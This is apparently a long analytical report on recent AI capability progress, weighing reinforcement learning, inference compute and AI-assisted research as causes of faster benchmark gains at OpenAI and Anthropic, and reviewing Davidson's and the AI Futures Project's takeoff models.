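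OpenAI published charts of o1's results on a mathematics contest against both RL compute and inference compute. From their slopes, Ord estimated in a 2025 essay that it took about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute is then worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

OpenAI increased both RL and inference compute about tenfold between o1 and o3. At Ord's exchange rate between the two, inference would account for two thirds of the resulting gain and RL for one third, or about 4 and 2 of the 6.5 points that separate the models on Anthropic's index. Ord's rate comes from one contest and one family of models, so this split illustrates his argument more than it measures each contribution.

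Whether the gains came from training or inference matters because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. If they came from inference, each advance also made the model more expensive to run. Ord has argued that the cost per hour of work is rising steeply and, for some models, is already close to human pay.

Extra inference can produce a steady-looking trend by brute force, meaning repeated attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, and any correct attempt counts as success, its success rate is 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic scale, this looks like a steady upward trend. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that such charts can't distinguish o1's gains from brute force. He guesses that o1 did better than brute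 force, since its long development would otherwise be hard to explain, but he says OpenAI's data don't show how much better.

One of the best-known charts of this kind came with an early version of o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that the model scored 75.7% at a lower compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. By the ECI's slope for ARC-AGI, the second score is worth about 4 ECI points more than the first. Such a small gain from that much more compute suggests that nobody could have reached o3's score by running a weaker model for longer. The comparison doesn't measure how much the first stretch of reasoning added, before the gains had shrunk so far.

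Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite. Much of the dispute is about what should count as a rise in cost. A two-hour task should cost more than a five-minute task, whether a person or an AI does it, so a rising cost per task proves little when tasks are getting longer. A reader of the Redwood post proposed checking whether inference cost doubles faster than the time horizon. If horizons grow sixfold, as they did between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and cost per task also grows sixfold, the AI's cost for an hour's worth of human work stays the same. Only a larger increase in cost per task would mean that developers were getting longer horizons by spending more per hour of work.

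The available figures mostly support Redwood's view on cost. In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. A later analysis on Redwood's blog found that a leading model cost a few percent as much as a human on tasks at its 50% horizon, and that this ratio had not been rising. Ord's figures are higher partly because cost depends on where one measures. Near the limit of a model's ability, a small extra chance of success can cost a great deal, while easier tasks cost the same model little.

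Ord and Redwood can both be partly right. Suppose a reasoning model writes 30 times as many tokens as GPT-4o would on some task, and the run costs $1, while an engineer would charge $150. The extra tokens may well be why it succeeds, as Ord says, and the cost is still trivial, as Redwood says. The low cost weakens the prediction that progress must soon stop for lack of money, but it does not show that inference contributed little. Ord's case for a large contribution still holds, though a model has to learn to use the extra tokens, and GPT-4o had not.

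### Better methods and the compute behind them

Because OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat, algorithmic progress must have improved something else, most likely the cost of running models, as with GPT-4o. Most RL compute goes into generating attempts, so a model that is cheaper to run lets a developer train on more attempts for the same money. It also lets users afford longer chains of thought. Part of the apparent growth in RL and inference compute may therefore be the result of better pretraining methods.

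In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a rough guess that algorithmic progress of all kinds was multiplying effective compute by about 4.5 a year, well above the usual estimate of 3 for pretraining. He thought progress on loss alone had been somewhat slower than 3 times a year because companies had shifted effort to RL and better data, but he had no good sense of how the total broke down. His estimate in the same post that training compute grows about 3.5 times a year is easier to check. It combines spending that grows 2.6 times a year with hardware that gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year.

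Finding better methods also takes compute, and OpenAI appears to use more of it for research than for the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the research and development money went to final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, unreleased runs and other research.

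The size of OpenAI's released models therefore doesn't reflect most of the compute it used in 2024. The companies probably found the recipes for reasoning models with part of that research budget, through trials too small or too unsuccessful to release. But Epoch AI's breakdown of spending by purpose relies on press reports about OpenAI's finances and Epoch's own estimates of training runs. It doesn't show how much a billion dollars of experiments raised scores on any index, or separate experiments on RL from experiments on pretraining.

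### Tools and scaffolds

A model with a good scaffold can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window. In 2024 researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, which let GPT-4 Turbo open files, edit them and run tests. With no new pretraining, it fixed 12.5% of the bugs in the SWE-bench collection, about three times the 3.8% fixed by the best earlier system, which could not interact with the code.

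By 2025 developers were training models to use such tools, so the effects of scaffolding and RL had become hard to separate. OpenAI said it trained o3 to reason about when and how to use tools, and gave it access to every tool in ChatGPT.

Tools explain only a minority of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, since o1 had already gained 15.5 points without this kind of tool training. Scaffolds matter more for time horizons, which are measured on agents doing long tasks, but METR's change of scaffold made little difference compared with the growth in horizons. A better scaffold would surely have helped GPT-4o, but only a little, because a better editor can't do much for an agent that loses track of its task after ten steps.

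### Practice on tasks that resemble the tests

The benchmarks that show the speed-up resemble the checkable tasks used in RL training, so developers can raise their scores without training on the test questions.

DeepSeek's figures give some idea of how far such training carries over to other subjects. From V3 to R1, scores rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on the AIME and from 59.1% to 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the training taught something beyond mathematics contests. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the gain in mathematics was more than three times the gain in science. That ratio assumes that the two tests have equal slopes, which they may not, but a larger gain in mathematics is what one would expect from the choice of training tasks.

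An index with many tests like the AIME will therefore rise faster under RL than one made up of tests like GPQA. Nobody outside the company knows which environments OpenAI used, so we can't tell how much this added to o3's 22 points.

### Half the pace at a fixed loss

Vladimir Ivanov's post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026) is the best attempt to measure everything outside pretraining at once. Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, asked how fast models improve when compared only with models whose pretraining went equally well.

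Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can run the pretrained version and measure its loss. Ivanov took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available pretrained version, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The 19 remaining models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the pretrained versions' losses on web text, code and a mix of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers.

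He then fitted a formula of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

to the 19 models. The coefficient c is the one that matters here. It is the yearly gain in ECI between models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

Using Epoch AI's method, Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). The 6.9 points a year is 52% of that total, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The remaining 6.4 points a year coincided with falling loss.

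The 52% estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. This partly answers Ord's complaint that OpenAI's measurements on code favor recent models, which developers train on more code. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate more, but 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

Ivanov concluded that if the result carries over to the leading companies, the limit on loss that Pachocki proposed would at most halve the speed of progress. The result also means that roughly half of recent progress in open models came from something other than pretraining, or at least from something loss doesn't measure.

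The true share from outside pretraining could be higher or lower than this estimate. Companies that pretrain well probably also do more and better RL. The formula then attributes some of the effect of their RL to low loss, which makes the share outside pretraining look too small. Developers of open models can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which would raise scores at a fixed loss without any comparable advance at the frontier. Training on public benchmarks would do the same. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate omits the jump that came with the first reasoning models.

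That omission is one reason to doubt that the 52% figure applies to the closed companies. At a fixed loss, OpenAI's scores rose much faster than those of Ivanov's open models. Even without the initial jump, OpenAI went from 142.7 on Epoch AI's index with o1 in December 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 the following August, a rate of about 11 points a year, on pretrained models whose loss had hardly changed. Nearly all of OpenAI's gain in that period came from outside pretraining. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion for 2023 to late 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

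But the figure might also overstate future progress. Ivanov doubts that his result would hold if post-training and inference became the only ways to improve. Companies would put more effort into both, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than 6.9 points a year. Progress could instead be slower if RL on an ageing pretrained model soon ran into diminishing returns. The 19 open models provide little evidence about either case, because their developers could also improve pretraining.

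### How far the credit can be divided

The split between pretraining and other sources of improvement is the best-supported finding. Three sets of comparisons between models with equal or nearly equal loss support it, from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight developers. The exact share varies because the companies did different things, with OpenAI's pretraining loss standing still while Anthropic's mostly fell.

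Within the rest, each input makes the other more effective, so there may be no correct way to divide the gain between them. Suppose that RL without long reasoning would have raised GPT-4o's score by 3 points, long reasoning without RL would have raised it by 4, and the two together raised it by 22. These numbers are invented, but the real ones probably follow a similar pattern. The extra 15 points appear only when both inputs are present. Ord could credit them to inference and an RL researcher could credit them to RL, and we couldn't settle the disagreement by measuring o3 further.

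OpenAI increased RL and inference compute by the same factor at the same time, so outsiders cannot separate their effects using the record of releases alone. Ord's rate of exchange is based on charts in which OpenAI varied one at a time. This is the right kind of evidence, but there is very little of it.

The contribution of better methods can't be estimated separately, because they made RL and inference more efficient and their effect is already counted there. A forecaster who needs a single number for 2024 and 2025 would do best to treat RL and inference as one input that grew quickly from almost nothing, and to attribute little of the score gains to pretraining at OpenAI and about half among the open-weight models.

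## Was the speed-up temporary?

The faster pace had not ended by December 2026. In 2025 and early 2026, several forecasters expected it to end soon because they attributed it to a one-time rise in spending on reinforcement learning (RL). They were largely right about how RL grew, but the faster pace lasted longer than they forecast. At Anthropic, scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. METR thinks AI systems that help with research now cause most of this second speed-up. nostalgebraist suspects instead that the gain from RL reached Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. Most of the evidence that could settle the matter is confidential.

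### The case for a one-off gain

RL compute could grow faster than total compute only while it was a small share of the total. In mid-2025, some people who followed METR's chart argued that it would not stay small much longer, since xAI had used nearly as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4. They expected RL to put progress less than a year ahead of the old time-horizon trend, after which the old pace would resume.

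*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, similarly forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, popst argued that AI assistance cannot have started the speed-up, because the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers. popst suspected a temporary boost from expensive methods that companies were scaling up from very low baselines.

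When RL catches up depends on how fast it grows and on whether the whole budget grows with it. Suppose RL starts at 1% of a company's training compute and catches up with pretraining when it reaches 50%. If RL compute multiplies by r each year and the total budget by g, RL's share multiplies by r/g, so the time in years is

t = ln(50) / ln(r/g)

| RL compute grows tenfold every | Budget stays flat | Budget grows fivefold a year |
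|---|---|---|
| year | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |
| six months | 10 months | 16 months |
| four months | 7 months | 9 months |

If RL grew tenfold a year while the budget grew fivefold, RL's share would only double each year, which would not have ended the speed-up by 2027. The forecast therefore depends on faster growth. OpenAI did go faster, scaling RL about tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. RL would also catch up sooner from a higher starting share. From 5%, roughly where DeepSeek was with R1, RL growing tenfold a year would catch up in one year on a flat budget and in just over three on a growing one.

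Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can double its share only once more, by taking all of pretraining's compute. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. A company that had been scaling RL tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, would slow to fivefold a year.

The estimate of "less than a year" also follows from arithmetic. If horizons double every four months for a year, they double three times, which would take 21 months at the old seven-month rate. Models would then be nine months ahead of the old trend, and the faster growth would have to last 16 months to put them a full year ahead.

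The budget can also grow faster. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Companies can spend that money on compute, which would delay the point at which RL has to slow down.

### The pace through 2026

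The longest time horizon in November 2025 was 5.3 hours, with Claude Opus 4.5. It would have grown to about 17 hours by November 2026 if the old pace had returned at the end of 2025, and to about 42 hours with four-month doublings. METR's November 2026 update put the best models at about a work week, or 40 hours, so there was no sign of a return to the old pace.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs up to 12 hours, and from there even seven-month doublings would reach 39 hours in a year. Todd also found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the recent trend at 50% success but on trend at 80%. Neither result suggests a slowdown, though, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's index was rising by about 14 points a year, as it had since the first reasoning models.

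The gain is also larger than the forecasters expected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought that to eight hours by November 2026. A 40-hour horizon is 2.3 doublings beyond that, or sixteen months of progress at the old rate.

The forecasters were right that RL compute could not keep growing much faster than everything else. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) thinks RL's share of training compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. There is also a hint that the speed-up is fading at OpenAI, which scaled RL first. Its best score on Epoch AI's index rose by only about 3 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, although two releases four months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

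They wrongly assumed that nothing else would speed up as RL slowed down. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain, and Anthropic's models improved sharply in the same months. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown by 2027, which could still happen. But a slowdown in 2027 would no longer be good evidence for the original argument, because by then companies would have several other inputs that could run out.

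### Anthropic's index and the Mythos Preview jump

The clearest sign of a new driver came from Anthropic, which tracks its models on AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's ECI. AECI combines public and internal benchmarks and includes unreleased models, so its scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on AECI, while a commenter in the same thread put its score on Epoch AI's index at 173. The commenter suspected that the weighting also varies between Anthropic's own publications, since the company gave the closely related Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.1.

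Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year on AECI until April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 161, roughly 5.8 points above that trend. At the earlier pace, those extra points would have taken four and a half months.

Anthropic's estimate of the new slope depended on where it placed the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The later bend leaves only about two months of releases for fitting the new slope, so a single jump makes that slope very steep.

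Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored close to the old trend. At the time, the speed-up seemed most naturally explained as a one-off jump, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. After interviewing the people behind the advance, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It did not publish the details because it considered them too sensitive.

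Some outsiders guessed that Anthropic had pretrained Mythos Preview on about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. Mythos Preview may have been an exception, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that, which makes pretraining compute a less likely explanation for Anthropic's progress over the whole year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

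METR had much better access than other outsiders. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

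METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

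In AP's (2026) account of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers their link to broader ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less precise.

METR's estimate relies heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace of progress before and after. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published earlier to 1.9 times.

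There could have been both a jump and a faster slope, though. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the scores quite well. The slope was 1.69 times the old one when the fit assumed that researchers took ten weeks to benefit from Mythos Preview. These are informal fits to a few points, and both figures fall within METR's interval.

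The choice of slope considerably changes a forecast for the following year. The old slope would add about 15 points, dprkay's about 25 and METR's about 29. At Epoch AI's original rate of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would grow roughly 8-fold, 32-fold or 56-fold, respectively.

Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

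Anthropic also cut short a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have mattered here because a shift of compute towards capabilities research could speed up progress without any help from AI. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

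### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate applies only to the current acceleration, because METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

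Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times its old rate, and METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase. If the contributions simply add up, AI is adding 0.72 times the old rate, or about 11 AECI points a year. Without it, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce a doubling. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argues that if training compute and better methods each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2.

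Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, and Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of about 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain from internal models at about 12 times.

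The match is less reassuring than it looks, because in April 2026 Anthropic estimated a much smaller overall speed-up from a given productivity gain than Cotra assumes. In an opt-in poll with 130 responses, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic estimated that this raised the overall pace by less than a factor of 2, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the reported gain. A 12-fold gain would be enough for a doubling under Cotra's assumptions but far too small under Anthropic's. Both the self-reports and the conversion to overall pace are uncertain, so they cannot confirm METR's 80%.

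Other evidence on researchers' output is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

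According to Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, OpenAI's figures show that its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose about tenfold between July and November 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 sees this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should bring similar benefits. But research could still have sped up, because compute limits how many experiments a company can run, and AI may help researchers choose better ones.

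METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Anthropic's safety policy also depends on the cause of the speed-up. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses a threshold when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI research assistance is a plausible reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Anthropic told prospective investors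 in its stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist offers an explanation in which AI assistance plays no necessary part. If RL had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in late 2025, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it is not. Instead, each company's pace roughly doubled once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's should need a different cause.

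On this reading, Anthropic overtook OpenAI because it was already improving slightly faster before either company's break and then roughly doubled that higher rate. nostalgebraist sees the same pattern on Epoch AI's public index, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks or on unreleased models.

METR's figures give this reading some support. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up since October 2025 shrank from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic started large-scale RL late, that would also explain the gap, since it would be speeding up after the companies ahead of it had already done so.

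METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also shows no second break at the frontier. At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 29 points a year would double the horizon about every two months, but METR's November update found a doubling every 3.6 months, no faster than in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose, because AECI points may not be equivalent to Epoch AI's and horizons above 16 hours are hard to measure.

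The published losses also suggest that much of Anthropic's extra speed came after pretraining. Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, about seven months apart, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237, or about 0.022 a year, which is close to Anthropic's long-run rate. Over the same period AECI rose by about 18 points, or 31 a year. The AECI estimate relies on a rough reading of Mythos Preview's score, and the two scores come from publications that may weight the benchmarks differently. Anthropic's loss fell faster if its unreleased November model is counted.

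But Anthropic was already using RL before late 2025. The scores oaoage lists for the three Claude Sonnet models with equal loss imply that post-training was already adding about 15 points a year by February 2025, the same pace METR uses as Anthropic's baseline. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have greatly increased its RL compute later in 2025. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company has published evidence of it.

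nostalgebraist's account also gives little comfort to people who expected a slowdown. He describes both companies' scores as rising in roughly straight lines after their breaks, so RL made progress faster and the gain then persisted. An unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 in November 2026, which a commenter in Lifland's thread put at 4.5 points above the company's best internal model in September. That is about 27 points a year, more than a year after the break.

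AI assistance and RL may also be hard to separate even in principle. Coding agents can write and test RL environments, so better agents would let Anthropic train on more of them. An increase in RL could therefore be partly a result of AI assistance. Some of the researchers METR interviewed also gave more ordinary causes. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

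### Evidence that would separate RL from AI assistance

The most useful data would be Anthropic's split of training compute between pretraining and RL for each model since 2024. METR's finding covers only how fast training compute grew, and a company can raise RL compute tenfold without increasing the total by moving compute from pretraining. A steep rise in RL's share in the second half of 2025 would make nostalgebraist's explanation much stronger, but if the share had already levelled off by then, a late RL gain could not explain the break. According to Mowshowitz, METR had access to training compute in each domain, so it probably knows the split.

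Companies scaled RL at different times, so comparing them could help identify the cause of the speed-up. After Grok 4, xAI had little of the one-off gain from scaling RL left. If its models also began improving about twice as fast in 2026, a late RL gain could not be the reason, and AI assistance or better pretraining would be more likely. If the timing of each company's speed-up instead tracked when it scaled RL, the case for AI assistance would weaken.

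Models come out some time after the research behind them, which makes the timing of the speed-up harder to interpret. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer than better post-training methods to show up in a model. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so most of the research behind it happened before coding agents of that quality existed. Such agents cannot have contributed much to its score, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered at the start. A speed-up caused by AI should have grown during 2026 as the tools improved. dprkay's best guess is a pace of about 1.5 times for much of that year and about 2 times by the autumn. That pattern fits AI assistance better than a single gain from RL, but the scores are too noisy to establish it.

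The accounts also predict different things for 2027. If late RL explains Anthropic's speed-up, the pace should fall once RL has taken the largest share of compute that Anthropic can spare, unless the compute budget starts growing faster. If AI assistance explains most of it, the pace should hold or increase, because each new model would make the next one easier to build. Anthropic could test this sooner by giving some research teams only older models for several months and comparing how many improvements each team found. But the experiment would slow those teams down, which a company in a race has reason to avoid.

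## How do compute-based takeoff models turn compute into capability?

These models multiply training compute by the efficiency of the training methods to get effective compute, then use a curve to convert effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. As AI takes over more research, methods improve faster, so effective compute also grows faster. The models differ mainly in where they place the curve. In 2023 Tom Davidson placed it using comparisons with earlier language models and with brains. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, placed it by extending METR's time-horizon trend. Neither model has a separate input for pretraining, so the effect of a pretraining stall depends on which number the forecaster changes to represent it.

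### Davidson's framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. At both points, there must also be enough chips to run AI in place of the people who now do the tasks.

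Two quantities determine how far AI has to progress. The first is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, which he adapted from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the compute needed to train something like a human brain. The second is the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20% milestone at 10³² effective operations.

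The evidence on the size of the gap is thin, and Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap would take two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Data on brain size and IQ suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. That implies a gap of two orders of magnitude, though Davidson admits the extrapolation is heroic.

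The speed of takeoff depends on how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Davidson split this growth into three factors: spending on the run, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. He expected investment to surge once AI could automate about 6% of tasks and its value became clear to companies and governments. The share of the world's AI chips in the largest run would then triple each year until it reached a ceiling. Total spending on chips would double about every three years, and algorithmic efficiency every 2.2 years.

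On these assumptions, effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year. After the share of chips stops rising, it grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. At an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further because AI may do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, unlimited AI labour would raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

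Davidson fitted past data and found that each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, while each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of computation per dollar. The table shows how his estimate changed as he added these effects.

| Davidson's calculation | Years from 20% to full automation |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with human investment only | 8 |
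| Full simulation, with human investment only | 12 |
| Full simulation, with AI helping research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The last figure is lower partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs under which existing AI could already have readily automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which ruled out some of the widest gaps. The simulation results also vary widely, with a tenth below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

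If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. The 20% milestone is then lower, so AI reaches it earlier and has more time to help with the remaining research.

Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. He deliberately assumed slow past algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, although measurements in particular fields suggested a doubling every one to two years. Ho and colleagues later found a doubling time of about eight months for language models. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by almost 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about three and a half years to cross without any help from AI.

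Davidson also accounted for inference compute. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. He estimated that letting AI think for longer could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and that this would bring his best-guess date forward by about five years. Reasoning models later relied heavily on this tradeoff. But the framework has no input for data or reinforcement learning (RL) environments, an omission Davidson listed among its limitations.

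He spent less time on what follows full automation, though he expected AI to go from matching professionals to far surpassing them in under a year. He and Houlden later modelled that stage in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

### The AI Futures Model and the time horizon

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the feedback between AI and research but uses METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with brains. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the forecasters extrapolate METR's 80% time horizon to the length at which they think an AI could do the job, then convert the doublings needed to get there into growth in effective compute.

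This requires knowing the current doubling time, the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and whether each doubling is easier than the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. The table gives rough estimates of the years needed to reach four possible horizon requirements, starting from one hour and taking a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Starting at 4 months, each doubling 10% faster |
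|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work month | 4.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 work year | 6.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 work years | 7.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 work years | 10.3 years | 5.9 years | 2.8 years |

The last column hardly depends on the requirement, because its doublings keep getting faster and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project favors it on theoretical grounds, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, but METR's data cannot confirm that growth is superexponential.

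The choice makes a large difference to the published dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, reported that switching his own settings to a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. The required horizon is also a guess, and Kokotajlo did not know whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year one would be needed. METR's tasks are far shorter than a work year, so its data cannot determine the required horizon.

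### How research labour and experiments combine

Once the forecasters have estimated how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, they draw a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve reaches 100% at the Automated Coder's level and is set to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. People and AI then share the coding tasks.

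Coding labour helps research only as far as the company can run experiments to test the code. The model first takes roughly the square root of coding labour, because adding workers in parallel brings diminishing returns. It then combines the result with experiment compute:

X = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

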